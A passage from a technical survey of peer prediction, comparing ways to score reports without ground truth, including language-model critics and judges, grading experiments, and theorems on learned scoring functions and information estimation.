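| Translation (two tasks) | 0.70–0.71 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Summarisation (seven tasks) | 0.73–0.77 | 0.64–0.70 | 0.65–0.73 |
| ICLR peer review | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

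Excluding GPPM, the critic did best in nine of the ten tasks, but its advantage was modest. It barely beat guessing on peer review, where reviewers can reasonably write about different things. Robertson and Koyejo added this second test after registering their study plan. They had also planned only three tasks, and four groups of responses instead of two.

The results also depended on the model. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced GPT-4o-mini on two of the tasks, a judge that could see the source separated the groups better than the critic did, by 4.7 units to 1.9 in translation and 9.7 to 6.7 in summarisation. The case for using the critic is therefore strongest when the judge is a weak model or cannot see the source.

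Robertson and Koyejo then altered the responses in four ways that preserved their meaning, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or inserting short tags. On summaries of Reddit posts, the critic's detection score fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. The judge given the source scored 0.54 to 0.67, and the judge without it scored 0.46 to 0.51.

However, the critic's raw scores rose slightly under all four alterations. Garbling can't raise the true information, but some of the tags depended on the context, so altered responses to the same post could share a tag. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the theory covers only changes to what a reporter already has, and that they didn't test reporters who deliberately fill their text with details of the source. Such details would make a match easier to recognise without making a summary more useful.

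### Repeated runs in place of peers

A language model can answer the same question many times, so the operator may not need a second reporter. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* uses these repeated answers to define a payment whose average equals the information that an answer carries about the task. This payment has two versions, and the simpler one works as follows.

1. Draw a task at random and get an answer from the model.
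2. Run the model again on the same task. If a critic says that the new answer is of a different type, pay −1 and stop.
3. Otherwise, run the model on newly drawn tasks until an answer of the original type appears.
4. Pay the number of runs in step 3, minus 1.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half of the tasks and "no" for the other half, and the model is right 90 per cent of the time. Two runs on the same task agree with probability 0.82. On fresh tasks, it takes two runs on average to get a match, so the average payment is $0.82\times1-0.18\times1=0.64$. This equals the chi-squared information between the task and the answer. The chi-squared information between two runs is only 0.41, because both runs contain random errors.

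In general, let $q$ be the probability of the original type of answer on this task and $p$ its probability on a random task. The model passes step 2 with probability $q$, and step 3 then takes $1/p$ runs on average, so the expected payment is $q/p-1$. Averaged over tasks and answers, this is the chi-squared information. The operator doesn't have to estimate $p$ or $q$. The earlier limits on exact payments from a fixed number of tasks don't apply, because the number of runs isn't fixed.

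The other version also counts how many runs on the original task it takes to find a match. If the matches take $n$ runs on fresh tasks and $m$ on the original one, it pays

$$\Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\Big)-\Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{m-1}\Big),$$

where a sum is zero if the match comes on the first run. The average is Shannon information.

For $k$ types of answer, the simpler version needs at most $k+2$ runs on average. That is at most four for yes-or-no answers, but it could be thousands if there are thousands of types. Payments for rare answers also vary widely. If an answer belongs to only one task in 1,000 and the model always gives it there, its payment averages 999, with a standard deviation of about 1,000.

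The theorem requires the runs to be independent and to have the same distribution, but it makes no assumption about the model's token probabilities. It also requires the critic to sort all possible answers into consistent types, so if the critic matches answer A with B and B with C, it must also match A with C. A language model that judges pairs one at a time may break this rule, and the operator can't detect this from a single comparison.

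Under these assumptions, reporting unchanged answers and using the best critic form an equilibrium with the highest possible shared payoff. But the payoff measures whether answers identify the task, not whether they are correct. A model that always swapped "yes" and "no" would also earn 0.64. A model that copied the question into every answer could earn the maximum if the critic treated different questions as different types. The critic gains from doing so because it shares the payoff. The proof assumes that the worker can only alter an answer it already has, which rules out copying, but a real language model can read the question. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* contains no experiments, so nobody has yet shown how much this matters.

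### Agreement with human ratings and resistance to manipulation

These scoring methods were hard to compare because their inventors tested them on different data. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tests to several of them on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The paper calls a score *statistically aligned* if it correlates with human ratings and *strategically aligned* if changes that add no relevant information don't raise it.

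They tested strategic alignment in two ways. Degradations removed information, for example by deleting every other sentence, and should lower the score. Manipulations changed the wording, tone or length without adding content, and shouldn't raise the score.

Xu and colleagues also developed a new version of the same-source critic. It splits the reference text into statements and asks a language model whether the text being scored supports each one. It then does the same with a reference from an unrelated task and subtracts the result. If Ann's review supports six of ten statements in Ben's review and one of ten in a review of another paper, a simple average gives a score of $0.6-0.1=0.5$. Vague praise scores low because it supports both reviews about equally.

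GEM, the first method in the table, uses the same difference of log-probabilities as Qiu and colleagues. The correlations shown are the lowest and highest across four datasets with human ratings.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations rewarded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (GEM) | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Same-source critic, whole text | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
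| Critic, statement by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |

The judges agree best with human raters but are by far the easiest to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewarded 20 manipulations as a judge but none as the critic in the statement-by-statement method, so the model itself isn't the reason the judges are easy to manipulate.

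A score passed a manipulation test if it didn't rise significantly, so a very noisy score can pass because none of its changes are significant. This may partly explain why the whole-text critic passed every manipulation test, since it also missed 15 degradations. The statement-level critic's record on these tests is more convincing because it detected 34 of the 37 degradations.

Five of the seven datasets use a reference answer, which is unavailable in peer prediction. Only the other two use another reviewer's text as the reference. On those two, the statement-level critic detected every degradation and rewarded no manipulation, while GEM rewarded six manipulations. Five of the six were in ICLR reviews, where rephrasing alone raised a review's GEM score, although by only 0.07 standard deviations.

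Xu and colleagues prove that if the average score is within $\epsilon$ of the true information for every manipulated version of a text, no manipulation can raise the average score by more than $2\epsilon$. This condition is stronger than the assumption behind GPPM, which covers only forecasts made from honest reviews. A model may be accurate on ordinary reviews but inaccurate on unusual ones, which a reporter who wants to cheat will look for. The tests used fixed manipulations, so they don't show what a model trained to raise its score would find.

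The comparison also shows that a payment with a better guarantee can work worse in practice. Xu and colleagues used the same token probabilities in the full Shannon version of the pairing payment, which subtracts a penalty for mismatched texts and so can't overpay on average. Its correlations with human ratings of two sets of student reviews were −0.22 and −0.36, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 for GEM. This is probably because the penalty is the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm, so if the model wrongly assigns a log-ratio of 8 to two unrelated texts, the payment falls by about 3,000.

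Every method had trouble with fluent answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote after seeing only a paper's abstract, the opening of a news story or the question itself. All three of the statement-level critic's misses were on such answers. But none of the three information-based methods in the table significantly rewarded them. On a set of medical questions, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them 1.18 standard deviations above the originals, and GPT-5-mini rated them 1.01 above.

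## How learned and hand-designed scorers compare in experiments

A fair comparison scores the same reports with several mechanisms. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, did this for students who grade one another's homework. Theirs is the only comparison in this section that includes the pairing mechanism, which learns its scoring function. The other comparisons cover hand-designed formulas, though some of these formulas use frequencies estimated from the reports.

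### Do better reports earn more?

A mechanism can give honest reporting the highest expected payment even though each person's actual payment depends mostly on luck. Burrell and Schoenebeck therefore ask for *measurement integrity*, which means that people who give better reports receive higher payments. This matters most when the payments are grades, because an 80 per cent chance of an A with a 20 per cent chance of an F isn't the same as a B.

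Burrell and Schoenebeck first simulated classes of 500 students. Each submission had a true grade from 0 to 10, averaging 7, and four classmates graded it. Effort reduced a grader's random error, and some graders were habitually generous or harsh, but all reported honestly. Burrell and Schoenebeck measured a report's quality by its squared distance from the true grade.

They then used four semesters of grades from an algorithms course at Northwestern University, with 49 to 94 students and 1,586 to 4,080 peer grades per semester. They treated the grade the course finally awarded as the "true" grade. Instructors set some of these grades, and an algorithm calculated the others partly from the peer grades, which favors any rule that rewards closeness to the consensus.

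The simplest payment in the study pays a student more the closer her grade is to the average of all the grades for that submission. No theorem supports it, but it tracked quality better than every peer-prediction mechanism. In the simulations, its correlation with quality approached 1 as the number of assignments grew.

The pairing mechanism with counted frequencies did worse than plain matching, which scores 1 when two graders agree and 0 otherwise, probably because it had too little data. With 11 possible grades, the table of ratios has 121 cells. The mechanism learns the table for one half of an assignment's submissions from the other half. In the smallest class, the half used for learning contains about 12 submissions with five graders each, or roughly 120 pairs of grades.

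### A grading model inside the pairing mechanism

Burrell and Schoenebeck also replaced the counted ratios with ratios from a statistical model that Piech and colleagues had developed for online courses. In this model, true grades follow a normal distribution, and each grader adds a personal bias and some random error.

1. Estimate the true grades and each grader's bias in turn, using each estimate to improve the other, until they settle.
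2. Calculate the ratio for each pair of grades from the model's formula, adjusted for the two graders' biases.
3. Apply the ordinary pairing payment with that ratio.

The model can also estimate how reliable each grader is, but the mechanism did better in simulations when Burrell and Schoenebeck gave every grader the same reliability, which leaves little more than one number per grader to learn. For the real classes, they took the mean and spread of true grades from the same semester's final grades. In practice, an operator would have to estimate these from earlier years.

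With Shannon's measure and the settings for the simulated class, two unbiased graders each score about 2.8 on a bonus task if both give it a 10, and 1.4 if both give it a 7. If the model estimates that Ann grades one point too high, it treats her 10 as a 9.

In the simulations, two versions of this mechanism, one using Shannon's measure and the other using the squared Hellinger distance (from $\Phi(a)=(1-\sqrt a)^2$), mostly tracked quality better than plain matching. In the real classes, both did about as well as plain matching on average, and the consensus payment still did better. The model helped most in the first quarter of the semester, when the mechanisms had the least data.

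The Hellinger version ranked students well, but the size of its payments was less informative because it occasionally fined someone heavily. When one grader gives a 3 and another a 10, the model gives that pair a probability near zero, and the formula then produces a bonus score of about −560, compared with about −12 under Shannon's measure.

### What strategic graders gain

To test resistance to strategic reporting, Burrell and Schoenebeck changed one honest student's reports at a time and recorded how many places she rose or fell in the ranking by payment. They tried six simple strategies, including always giving a 10, adding random noise, and merging neighbouring grades. In the simulated classes of 100, they also varied how many other students were using the strategy.

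Students could easily exploit the consensus payment by hedging, or reporting a grade halfway between their impression and the usual 7. A student who thinks a submission deserves a 3 would report a 5. This works because scoring by squared distance rewards the best guess of the average, and a low impression is partly due to the student's own error. Correcting for bias didn't remove the problem.

With the grading model and Shannon's measure, the pairing mechanism gave essentially no average gain to any of the six strategies, however many students used them. The next table shows the results for the real classes.

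| Payment | Proved guarantee | How well it tracked quality | Gains from strategic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, with or without the model | None | Best | Common |
| Plain matching | Honesty is an equilibrium if a peer's likeliest grade is always one's own | Middling | Common |
| Peer Truth Serum (matches on rare grades pay more) | Honesty if published grade frequencies are close to the student's beliefs | Below plain matching | Few |
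| Pairing, counted ratios, total variation | Approximately informed truthful | Below plain matching | Some |
| Pairing, counted ratios, other measures | Approximately strongly truthful | Below plain matching | Common |
| Pairing, grading model, Shannon or Hellinger | Approximately strongly truthful if the model is accurate | Similar to plain matching | Few |

Mechanisms with stronger theoretical guarantees did not reliably perform better. Among the versions with counted ratios, the one with the weakest guarantee resisted strategic reports best. An approximate guarantee depends on an accurate estimate, and a class of 50 students provides too few grades for one. The determinant mechanism has the strongest guarantee, but it needs at least 22 tasks when there are 11 possible grades. Each simulated student graded only four submissions per assignment, so the mechanism would have given everyone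 a score of zero. It performed poorly even after Burrell and Schoenebeck reduced the grades to "below 7" and "7 or above".

The proof for the pairing mechanism also doesn't cover the model-based version, despite its good results. The proof requires a scoring function that doesn't depend on the scored tasks, but the model-based version estimates bias from the same grades it then rewards. Burrell and Schoenebeck acknowledge that students can influence such estimates, but their six strategies didn't include a deliberate attempt to do so.

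Another set of simulations measured how well payments ranked students by effort. The consensus payment with the grading model typically ordered about 65 per cent of pairs of students correctly, slightly more than the Hellinger version of the pairing mechanism. Once 40 of the 100 students were hedging, the Hellinger version was arguably better. Pairing each student with an estimate of the true grade instead of a classmate made some versions slightly more resistant to strategic reports, but their payments tracked effort less well.

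### How much checking a mechanism replaces

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures what a mechanism is worth to an operator, which a correlation between pay and quality doesn't show. It compares each mechanism with spot-checking, where the operator buys the correct answers to a random share of the tasks and pays people for accuracy on those. A mechanism's *spot-check equivalence* is the largest share at which it performs at least as well as spot-checking. A value of 0 means it is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it is as good as checking every task.

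Performance here can mean measurement integrity or *sensitivity*, which is the change in a worker's expected score per unit of effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Suppose two workers compete for a single prize and effort $e$ costs $e^2$. The quality of a worker's reports equals her effort plus random noise with variance 1, and the mechanism adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Sensitivity and the correlation between score and quality are then both

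$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

and the prize needed to sustain effort $e$ is $4e\sqrt{\pi(1+\sigma^2)}$, provided that it covers the workers' costs. Raising $\sigma^2$ from 0 to 3 halves both measures and doubles the prize.

Xu and colleagues prove that, in large groups, each measure is a linear function of the other if qualities and scores are normally distributed and the scores are independent across people. This is useful because the operator can estimate sensitivity without knowing any correct answers. To do this, the operator replaces some of one worker's reports with random ones, records how much that worker's score falls, repeats this for many workers, and divides the average fall by the spread of scores.

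In their main simulation, Xu and colleagues had 50 workers each label 50 of 500 tasks, with four possible labels. At full effort, a worker was right 67 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the true label. Without effort, she guessed at random. They took the full-effort error rates from people who had labelled tweets about the weather. Each worker's pay depended on how many others she outscored.

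When workers made 60 per cent of full effort, plain matching and the Peer Truth Serum worked better than checking 60 per cent of the tasks. Correlated Agreement and two payments based on estimated mutual information worked slightly less well than checking 50 per cent. The determinant mechanism did badly because its scores were noisy. All the methods worked poorly when everyone made little effort, because careless peers are a poor standard of comparison. Giving each worker more tasks helped Correlated Agreement and the mutual information payments, because they must estimate a table of frequencies, but it didn't change the results for plain matching or the Peer Truth Serum.

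These figures don't show that plain matching is the best choice. The simulated workers always reported what they saw, so a rule's results didn't suffer if it encouraged lying. The four labels were also about equally common, which removes most of the incentive to report the popular one. The figures also provide little evidence about learned scorers. Correlated Agreement and the mutual information payments used frequencies estimated from the reports being scored, whereas the pairing mechanism, which Xu and colleagues cite but don't test, learns from separate tasks.

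Their results appear to contradict Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, who claimed in the title of a 2016 paper that peer prediction "makes things worse" than spot-checking alone. In that paper's model, workers who make no effort all see the same easily observed signal and agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues point out that the paper's theorem therefore assumes a spot-check equivalence of zero. The theorem also fixes the size of the payments, although an operator who checks fewer tasks could pay more for each. Xu and colleagues accept that easily observed signals are still a strong objection in practice. For instance, people who rate a chatbot's answers can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

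### Reporters who don't value payments linearly

Most truthfulness proofs compare average scores. If an operator pays a fixed bonus for any score above a threshold, honesty can stop being the best strategy even though it still earns the highest average score.

Suppose Ben says "no dog" for 10 per cent of photographs. Ann, if honest, would also say it for 10 per cent, and they would both say it for 6 per cent. The Peer Truth Serum pays 10 for a match on "no dog" and 1.11 for a match on "dog". Ann would earn an average of 1.56 per photograph by answering honestly and 1 by always saying "no dog". But always saying "no dog" would raise her chance of winning the larger payment from 6 to 10 per cent, so she would do it if she cared only about that payment.

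*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* proposes a stricter standard, the *stochastically dominant truthfulness* that Chen and colleagues proved for their ranking mechanism. If $S$ is a reporter's score when her peers are honest, the standard requires

$$\Pr(S\ge t\mid\text{honest})\;\ge\;\Pr(S\ge t\mid\text{any other strategy})$$

for every score $t$. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. The standard doesn't cover payment by rank, which Xu and colleagues used, because a lie can also change how a reporter's score varies with other people's.

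An operator can convert any truthful mechanism with bounded scores into a lottery for a single prize. The chance of winning rises linearly with the score, from zero at the lowest possible score to certainty at the highest. Because there is only one prize, the only benefit of a higher score is a better chance of winning it.

This also works for the pairing mechanism. In the earlier example with three grades for a paper, under the chi-squared payment and the ideal scoring function, an honest reviewer would win with probability 0.551, and a reviewer who always says "neutral" would win with probability 0.531. But a single lottery discards most of the information in a batch. For plain matching on 100 tasks, it would make the score a tenth as sensitive. Dividing the tasks into $K$ groups, each with its own lottery, makes the score $\sqrt K$ times as sensitive as a single lottery on one group's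 score.

### Enforced agreement

Plain matching needs no lottery, but it encourages people to report the more common answer too often. *Enforced agreement* removes this incentive by setting in advance how many times each answer will appear. If a reporter says "yes" too often, the operator changes randomly chosen "yes" answers to "no" until the counts match those set in advance, and then pays for matches.

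For example, Ann said "yes" to five of the eight photographs in the earlier table. If the target is four of each answer, the operator changes one of those "yes" answers at random, and she then matches Ben on an average of 5.4 photographs. If she had said "yes" every time, the operator would change four answers, and her average would fall to 4.

For two positively correlated signals, enforced agreement is stochastically dominant truthful whatever the target. It fixes the final number of "yes" answers, so a lie can only move some of them from photographs where Ann saw a dog to photographs where she didn't, and move the same number of "no" answers the other way. Ben is more likely to say "yes" where Ann saw a dog than where she didn't, so both moves make him less likely to agree with her.

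The proof fails with more than two signals, because changing answers then creates new ways to gain by lying. With three signals, the stronger guarantee holds only in a very special case. If the operator knows how the signals are related, they can choose the changes so that honesty still gives the highest average score.

The next table orders the mechanisms by typical sensitivity, from highest to lowest.

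| Mechanism | Condition for the stronger guarantee | Needs lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | A peer's likeliest signal is always one's own | No |
| Enforced agreement | Two positively correlated signals | No |
| Peer Truth Serum | Each signal is likeliest for a peer when one has it oneself | Yes |
| Correlated Agreement | None | Yes |

The measurements come from simulated reports based on two real datasets. In one, people judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis, and in the other they sorted tweets into four categories of sentiment. With two signals, enforced agreement was more sensitive than the Peer Truth Serum unless the two signals were within about three percentage points of an even split. A target that matched the prior worked nearly as well as the best possible one. Even an equal target for both answers, which requires no knowledge of the prior, beat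 the Peer Truth Serum in most settings. With four signals, the Peer Truth Serum with lotteries was the most sensitive mechanism that kept the stronger guarantee. Correlated Agreement came last because it uses two tasks for each score, and only one of them responds to effort.

Higher sensitivity also lowered the cost of motivating simulated workers. When workers earned a fixed bonus for scoring above the 75th percentile of a previously simulated distribution, enforced agreement needed the smallest budget at all four effort levels tested. With this bonus, it also cost less than the best truthful mechanism that paid in proportion to the score, especially when the operator wanted high effort. The simulated workers responded to incentives exactly as specified in the model. The comparison leaves out the pairing mechanism, so it doesn't show how a learned scoring function would perform after the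 conversion to lotteries.

### Reporters who learn from their payments

These comparisons all treat a reporter's strategy as fixed, but people who answer many tasks can change their strategies based on what has paid well. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves the earlier point that no-regret learning doesn't guarantee honesty, for every payment rule that uses only a fixed number of recent rounds. Under such a rule, two people can follow a prearranged series of answers that doesn't depend on their signals and still have no regret in the long run.

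The positive result is for the two-signal version of Correlated Agreement that uses Ben's answer to the previous task for Ann's penalty. In each round, Ann can report honestly, report the opposite, always say "yes" or always say "no".

The two constant strategies can't build up an advantage. If Ann always says "yes", she gains 1 whenever Ben says "yes" and loses it again in the next round, so her total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and for swapping always sum to zero, so at any time at least one of them is zero or higher. Once both reporters have a large total for honesty, each is likely to be honest again, which raises the other's total for honesty further.

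With probability 1, both reporters eventually settle on honesty or both settle on swapping, under these conditions:

- The two signals of each kind coincide often enough. Both "yes" and both "no" must each be more likely than either kind of disagreement.
- Each reporter chooses using the totals that all four strategies would have earned so far. She applies the same rule in every round, treats the strategies alike and never favours one with a lower total.
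- As one strategy's lead grows, the chance of choosing another falls to zero, and it falls fast enough.

Positive correlation alone doesn't satisfy the first condition. The two diners both have a low impression 10 per cent of the time, but each kind of disagreement occurs 15 per cent of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

After Sergey Alexeev found an error in the 2022 proof, a revised version of the paper added the requirement that the chance of straying fall quickly enough as the lead grows. The lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. If the chance of straying were one divided by the lead, it would shrink to zero, but a reporter would still stray infinitely many times. Methods that reduce the chance exponentially, such as multiplicative weights, satisfy the requirement.

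The paper's simulations add little support. They ran 400 times for 800 rounds each with several learning methods, but the revision reports that the listed signal probabilities added up to 1.2 instead of 1 and that the code used a distribution that violates the first condition. The measure of convergence also counted pairs that settled on the same constant answer.

The payment rule is fixed, so neither the theorem nor the simulations involve a learned scorer. If the operator refitted the scoring function as reports came in, the gains and losses from a constant answer would no longer cancel from one round to the next, and this proof wouldn't apply.

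## What can be proved about a learned scorer

When an operator fits a scoring function to people's reports, each person's answers affect both the payment rule and that person's payment under it. A proof of truthfulness therefore has to limit what a person can gain from any strategy, including misreporting to spoil the training data. This problem doesn't arise in an auction if the designer trains the network that sets payments before anyone bids, because a false bid can't change the payment rule.

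### A ceiling for every strategy and a floor for honesty

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* combines two bounds for the pairing mechanism. When the reporters use strategies $\theta$, Ann's average payment is at most $F(\theta)$, whatever scoring function the operator learns. When everyone is honest, the operator learns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a scoring function that gives her an average payment of at least $F(\text{honest})-\epsilon$. So when learning succeeds, her average payment is higher under honesty than under $\theta$ by at least $F(\text{honest})-F(\theta)-\epsilon$.

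Schoenebeck and Yu prove the ceiling on what people who lie can earn by treating lies under one prior as honest reports under another. The operator sees only the reports, so people who lie earn exactly what honest people would earn if the honest people's signals had the same distribution as the false reports. The inequality behind the pairing mechanism then limits that payment.

The failure probability $\delta$ matters as much as $\epsilon$. In the example with three grades for a paper, honest reviewers can earn 0.04 on average under the chi-squared payment. Suppose learning fails once in 100 batches, and the bad function then costs honest reviewers 10 on average. Ann decides how to report before she knows whether learning will fail, so her expected payment falls by 0.1, which leaves her worse off than if she had always said "neutral". Total variation avoids this because its payments can't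 fall below −1. She could have earned at most 0.08 under that measure, so a failure once in 100 batches costs her at most 0.011. An operator who uses a neural network with another measure can limit the loss by restricting the range of the network's scores.

### Why relabelled answers can earn as much as honest ones

The substitution that gives the ceiling also rules out a stronger guarantee. Suppose Ann and Ben label photographs from one of two collections. Dogs appear in 70 per cent of the photographs in the first collection and 30 per cent in the second. Ann and Ben are equally accurate on both kinds of photograph, and the operator doesn't know which collection they have.

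1. Let $a$ be Ann's average payment when both are honest about the first collection, and $b$ her average payment when both are honest about the second.
2. If both swap "dog" and "no dog" on the first collection, their reports look exactly like honest reports on the second. Ann therefore earns $b$.
3. If both swap on the second collection, their reports look like honest reports on the first, and she earns $a$.
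4. For honesty to pay strictly more than swapping on the first collection, $a$ must exceed $b$. On the second collection, $b$ must exceed $a$.

The two can't both be true. The argument doesn't depend on how the operator calculates the payment, so a larger network or an unlimited number of tasks wouldn't help. Schoenebeck and Yu make the same argument for any number of signals, using the relabelling that restores the original names in step 3.

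*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* proves a version of this result in which only one reporter swaps the names of the signals. Suppose Ben says "high" 80 per cent of the time after one of Ann's signals and 20 per cent of the time after the other. If the operator can't tell from these figures which of Ann's signals is "high", he can't make honesty strictly better for her than swapping the names. If he knows that Ann's and Ben's signals are positively correlated, he can tell which is which, and Ann can no longer swap them on her own without loss.

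That knowledge doesn't stop Ann and Ben from swapping together, because they still agree. The operator would also have to know, for example, that most of the photographs show dogs. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of information to choose between two sets of error rates. A model trained on correctly labelled photographs from elsewhere can also supply it. The impossibility applies to payment rules that use only the reports, and such a model uses outside information.

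The argument covers relabelling but not garbling. If Ann reports some of her "dog" signals as "no dog" at random, no reporting strategy can recover the original signals, so step 3 fails.

### No exact payment for a divergence

Honest reporters reach Schoenebeck and Yu's ceiling only if the operator uses the ideal scoring function. If the operator could always learn that function from a finite number of tasks, the average honest payment would equal the $\Phi$-divergence exactly, whatever the prior, which would make the payment an *unbiased estimator* of the divergence. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that no such estimator exists if both reporters have more than two possible signals and $\Phi$ is twice differentiable.

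The proof compares two kinds of function. With $m$ tasks, there are finitely many possible sets of reports, and the probability of each set is a product of $m$ entries from the table of joint probabilities. The average payment is the sum of each set's payment times its probability, so it is a polynomial in the joint probabilities of degree at most $m$.

Most divergences aren't polynomials. Suppose Ann and Ben always agree and both say "yes" with probability $p$. Their Shannon mutual information is

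$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

and its slope becomes infinite as $p$ approaches zero. No polynomial behaves this way, so no payment formula can have the right average for every $p$.

For other choices of $\Phi$, Schoenebeck and Yu use two families of priors with three signals. In the first, all signals are equally common, and the average can match the divergence only if $\Phi$ is a polynomial. In the second, the reporters always agree. A term $a^k$ in $\Phi$ then contributes $s^{2-k}$ to the divergence for a signal with probability $s$, and $s^{2-k}$ is a polynomial only if $k$ is at most 2.

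Schoenebeck and Yu conclude that $\Phi$ would have to be linear, but their 2020 proof leaves a gap. The chi-squared choice, $\Phi(a)=a^2-1$, passes both tests. A third family of priors closes the gap. Let Ann and Ben both say "yes" with probability $(1-b)/2$ and both say "no" with the same probability. With the remaining probability $b$, Ann says "yes" and Ben says "no". The chi-squared divergence is then

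$$\left(\frac{1-b}{1+b}\right)^2,$$

which isn't a polynomial in $b$. Splitting an answer at random into two equivalent ones doesn't change the divergence, so the example also works with three or more signals.

The theorem limits the pairing mechanism to approximate guarantees, because $\epsilon$ can't be zero for every prior. It doesn't apply to mechanisms that pay something other than a divergence.

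### Measures with an exact payment

An operator's prior knowledge about the signals can reduce a divergence to a polynomial. For yes-or-no answers, total variation equals $2\,\lvert\det U\rvert$, where $U$ is the table of joint probabilities. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so no payment formula can equal it exactly on average. But an operator who knows that the signals are positively correlated can drop the absolute value and pay $2\det U$ on average, as the Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism does.

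The determinant mechanism needs no such knowledge, because squaring also removes the kink. For $C$ possible answers, the squared determinant is a polynomial of degree $2C$. Kong proves that any polynomial measure of degree $d$ can be estimated without bias from $d$ tasks. The operator uses a separate task for each probability in a product, replacing the probability with 1 if that pair of answers occurred on the task and 0 if it did not.

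For yes-or-no answers, this gives a simple payment based on four tasks. The operator scores tasks 1 and 2 together. The score is 1 if both reporters say "yes" to task 1 and both say "no" to task 2. It is −1 if Ann says "yes" and Ben says "no" to task 1, and Ann says "no" and Ben says "yes" to task 2. Otherwise it is 0. The average score is $\det U$. The operator then scores tasks 3 and 4 the same way and multiplies the two scores.

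The average is exact, but the payment carries very little information. For the two diners in the first section, $\det U$ is 0.0375, so the average payment is about 0.0014. They receive 1 or −1 in fewer than one in 140 batches of four, and nothing in the rest.

Kong's volume measures, whose weighting a program could optimise, also have exact payments if the weighting is a non-negative polynomial. One example gives most weight to the middle of the space, where reports are noisy. It penalises a reporter more for garbling only one of her two signals, but it needs eight tasks instead of four. Higher-degree weightings need still more tasks.

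### What several tasks make possible

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, by Zheng, Yu and Chen, studies which signals an operator can elicit, given what he knows about the prior. In the earlier example, no single payment table worked for all three restaurants. The beliefs after a high and a low signal were 0.8 and 0.4 for the first restaurant, 0.9 and 0.7 for the second, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the third.

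Suppose diners rate a batch of similar restaurants, all of one of these three kinds. For the three kinds, the overall shares of "high" reports are 0.67, 0.875 and 0.125, and each lies between the two beliefs for its kind. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism, "high" is the better report exactly when a diner's belief exceeds the overall share. The mechanism therefore works for all three kinds, even though the operator doesn't know which one he has.

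Zheng, Yu and Chen generalise this to *scoring mechanisms*, which pay separately for each of Ann's reports by comparing it with other people's reports on all the tasks. For any given frequencies of the other people's reports, a power diagram must separate the beliefs that can follow different signals of Ann's. The diagram may change with these frequencies, but with $T$ tasks its centres and weights must be polynomials in the frequencies of degree at most $T-1$, for the same reason that the average of an estimator is a polynomial. When both conditions hold, the payments can be derived from the diagrams.

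The same limits apply to a fixed network that scores one report at a time. With two tasks, the centres and weights can change only linearly with the frequencies, however complicated the network is. Training also can't succeed if the same belief could follow two different signals while the frequencies stay the same. For example, if half of all reports are "high" and the operator doesn't know whether Ann's signals agree or disagree with Ben's, a belief of 0.8 could follow either of her signals.

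Suppose a paper can have three levels of quality, and an operator wants each of two reviewers to summarize her belief by reporting only the quality she expects on average. If he could later observe the true quality, a quadratic scoring rule would make honesty strictly best. Zheng, Yu and Chen prove that when he cannot observe it, no scoring mechanism can do this, provided the reviewers' signals are independent given the quality and he is unsure how accurate the signals are. He has to ask for something equivalent to each reviewer's full probabilities for the three levels.

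### When an approximate guarantee is empty

An approximate guarantee does not prove that honesty scores higher if its error is larger than honesty's advantage. In the three-grade example, that advantage is 0.04 over a constant answer. In Schoenebeck and Yu's bounds, the number of tasks needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many tasks.

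Some lies can be ruled out only if the error is much smaller. If Ann reports a tenth of her neutral opinions as "reject" and the operator refits the function, her average payment falls by less than 0.001. Ruling out this lie takes about 1,800 times as many tasks as ruling out a constant answer. Since she could change even fewer opinions, no finite number of tasks is enough to prove that honesty is strictly best. The practical harm is limited, because lies that barely reduce her payment also remove almost no information.

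For the method that counts how often each pair of grades occurs, the theorem requires around $10^{16}$ learning tasks for an error of 0.04, ignoring an unspecified constant. The earlier first-order calculation suggests that a few hundred are enough. The theorem requires more because it has to cover every prior in a large class, including those with very rare signals.

### What a sample can say about mutual information

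In general, the operator can't replace a theorem by measuring how informative the reports are. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can use $N$ samples to give a reliable lower bound on mutual information that exceeds a constant multiple of $\ln N$, unless it assumes something about the distribution. The result covers neural estimators such as MINE, which train a network to maximise a lower bound, much as the discriminative version of the pairing mechanism does.

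*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a related theorem for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$. In peer prediction, $p$ would be the distribution of matched pairs and $q$ that of mismatched pairs. Suppose a method takes $n$ samples from each distribution and gives a lower bound on the divergence that, for any $p$ and $q$, is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then the bound is at most $\ln n$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$.

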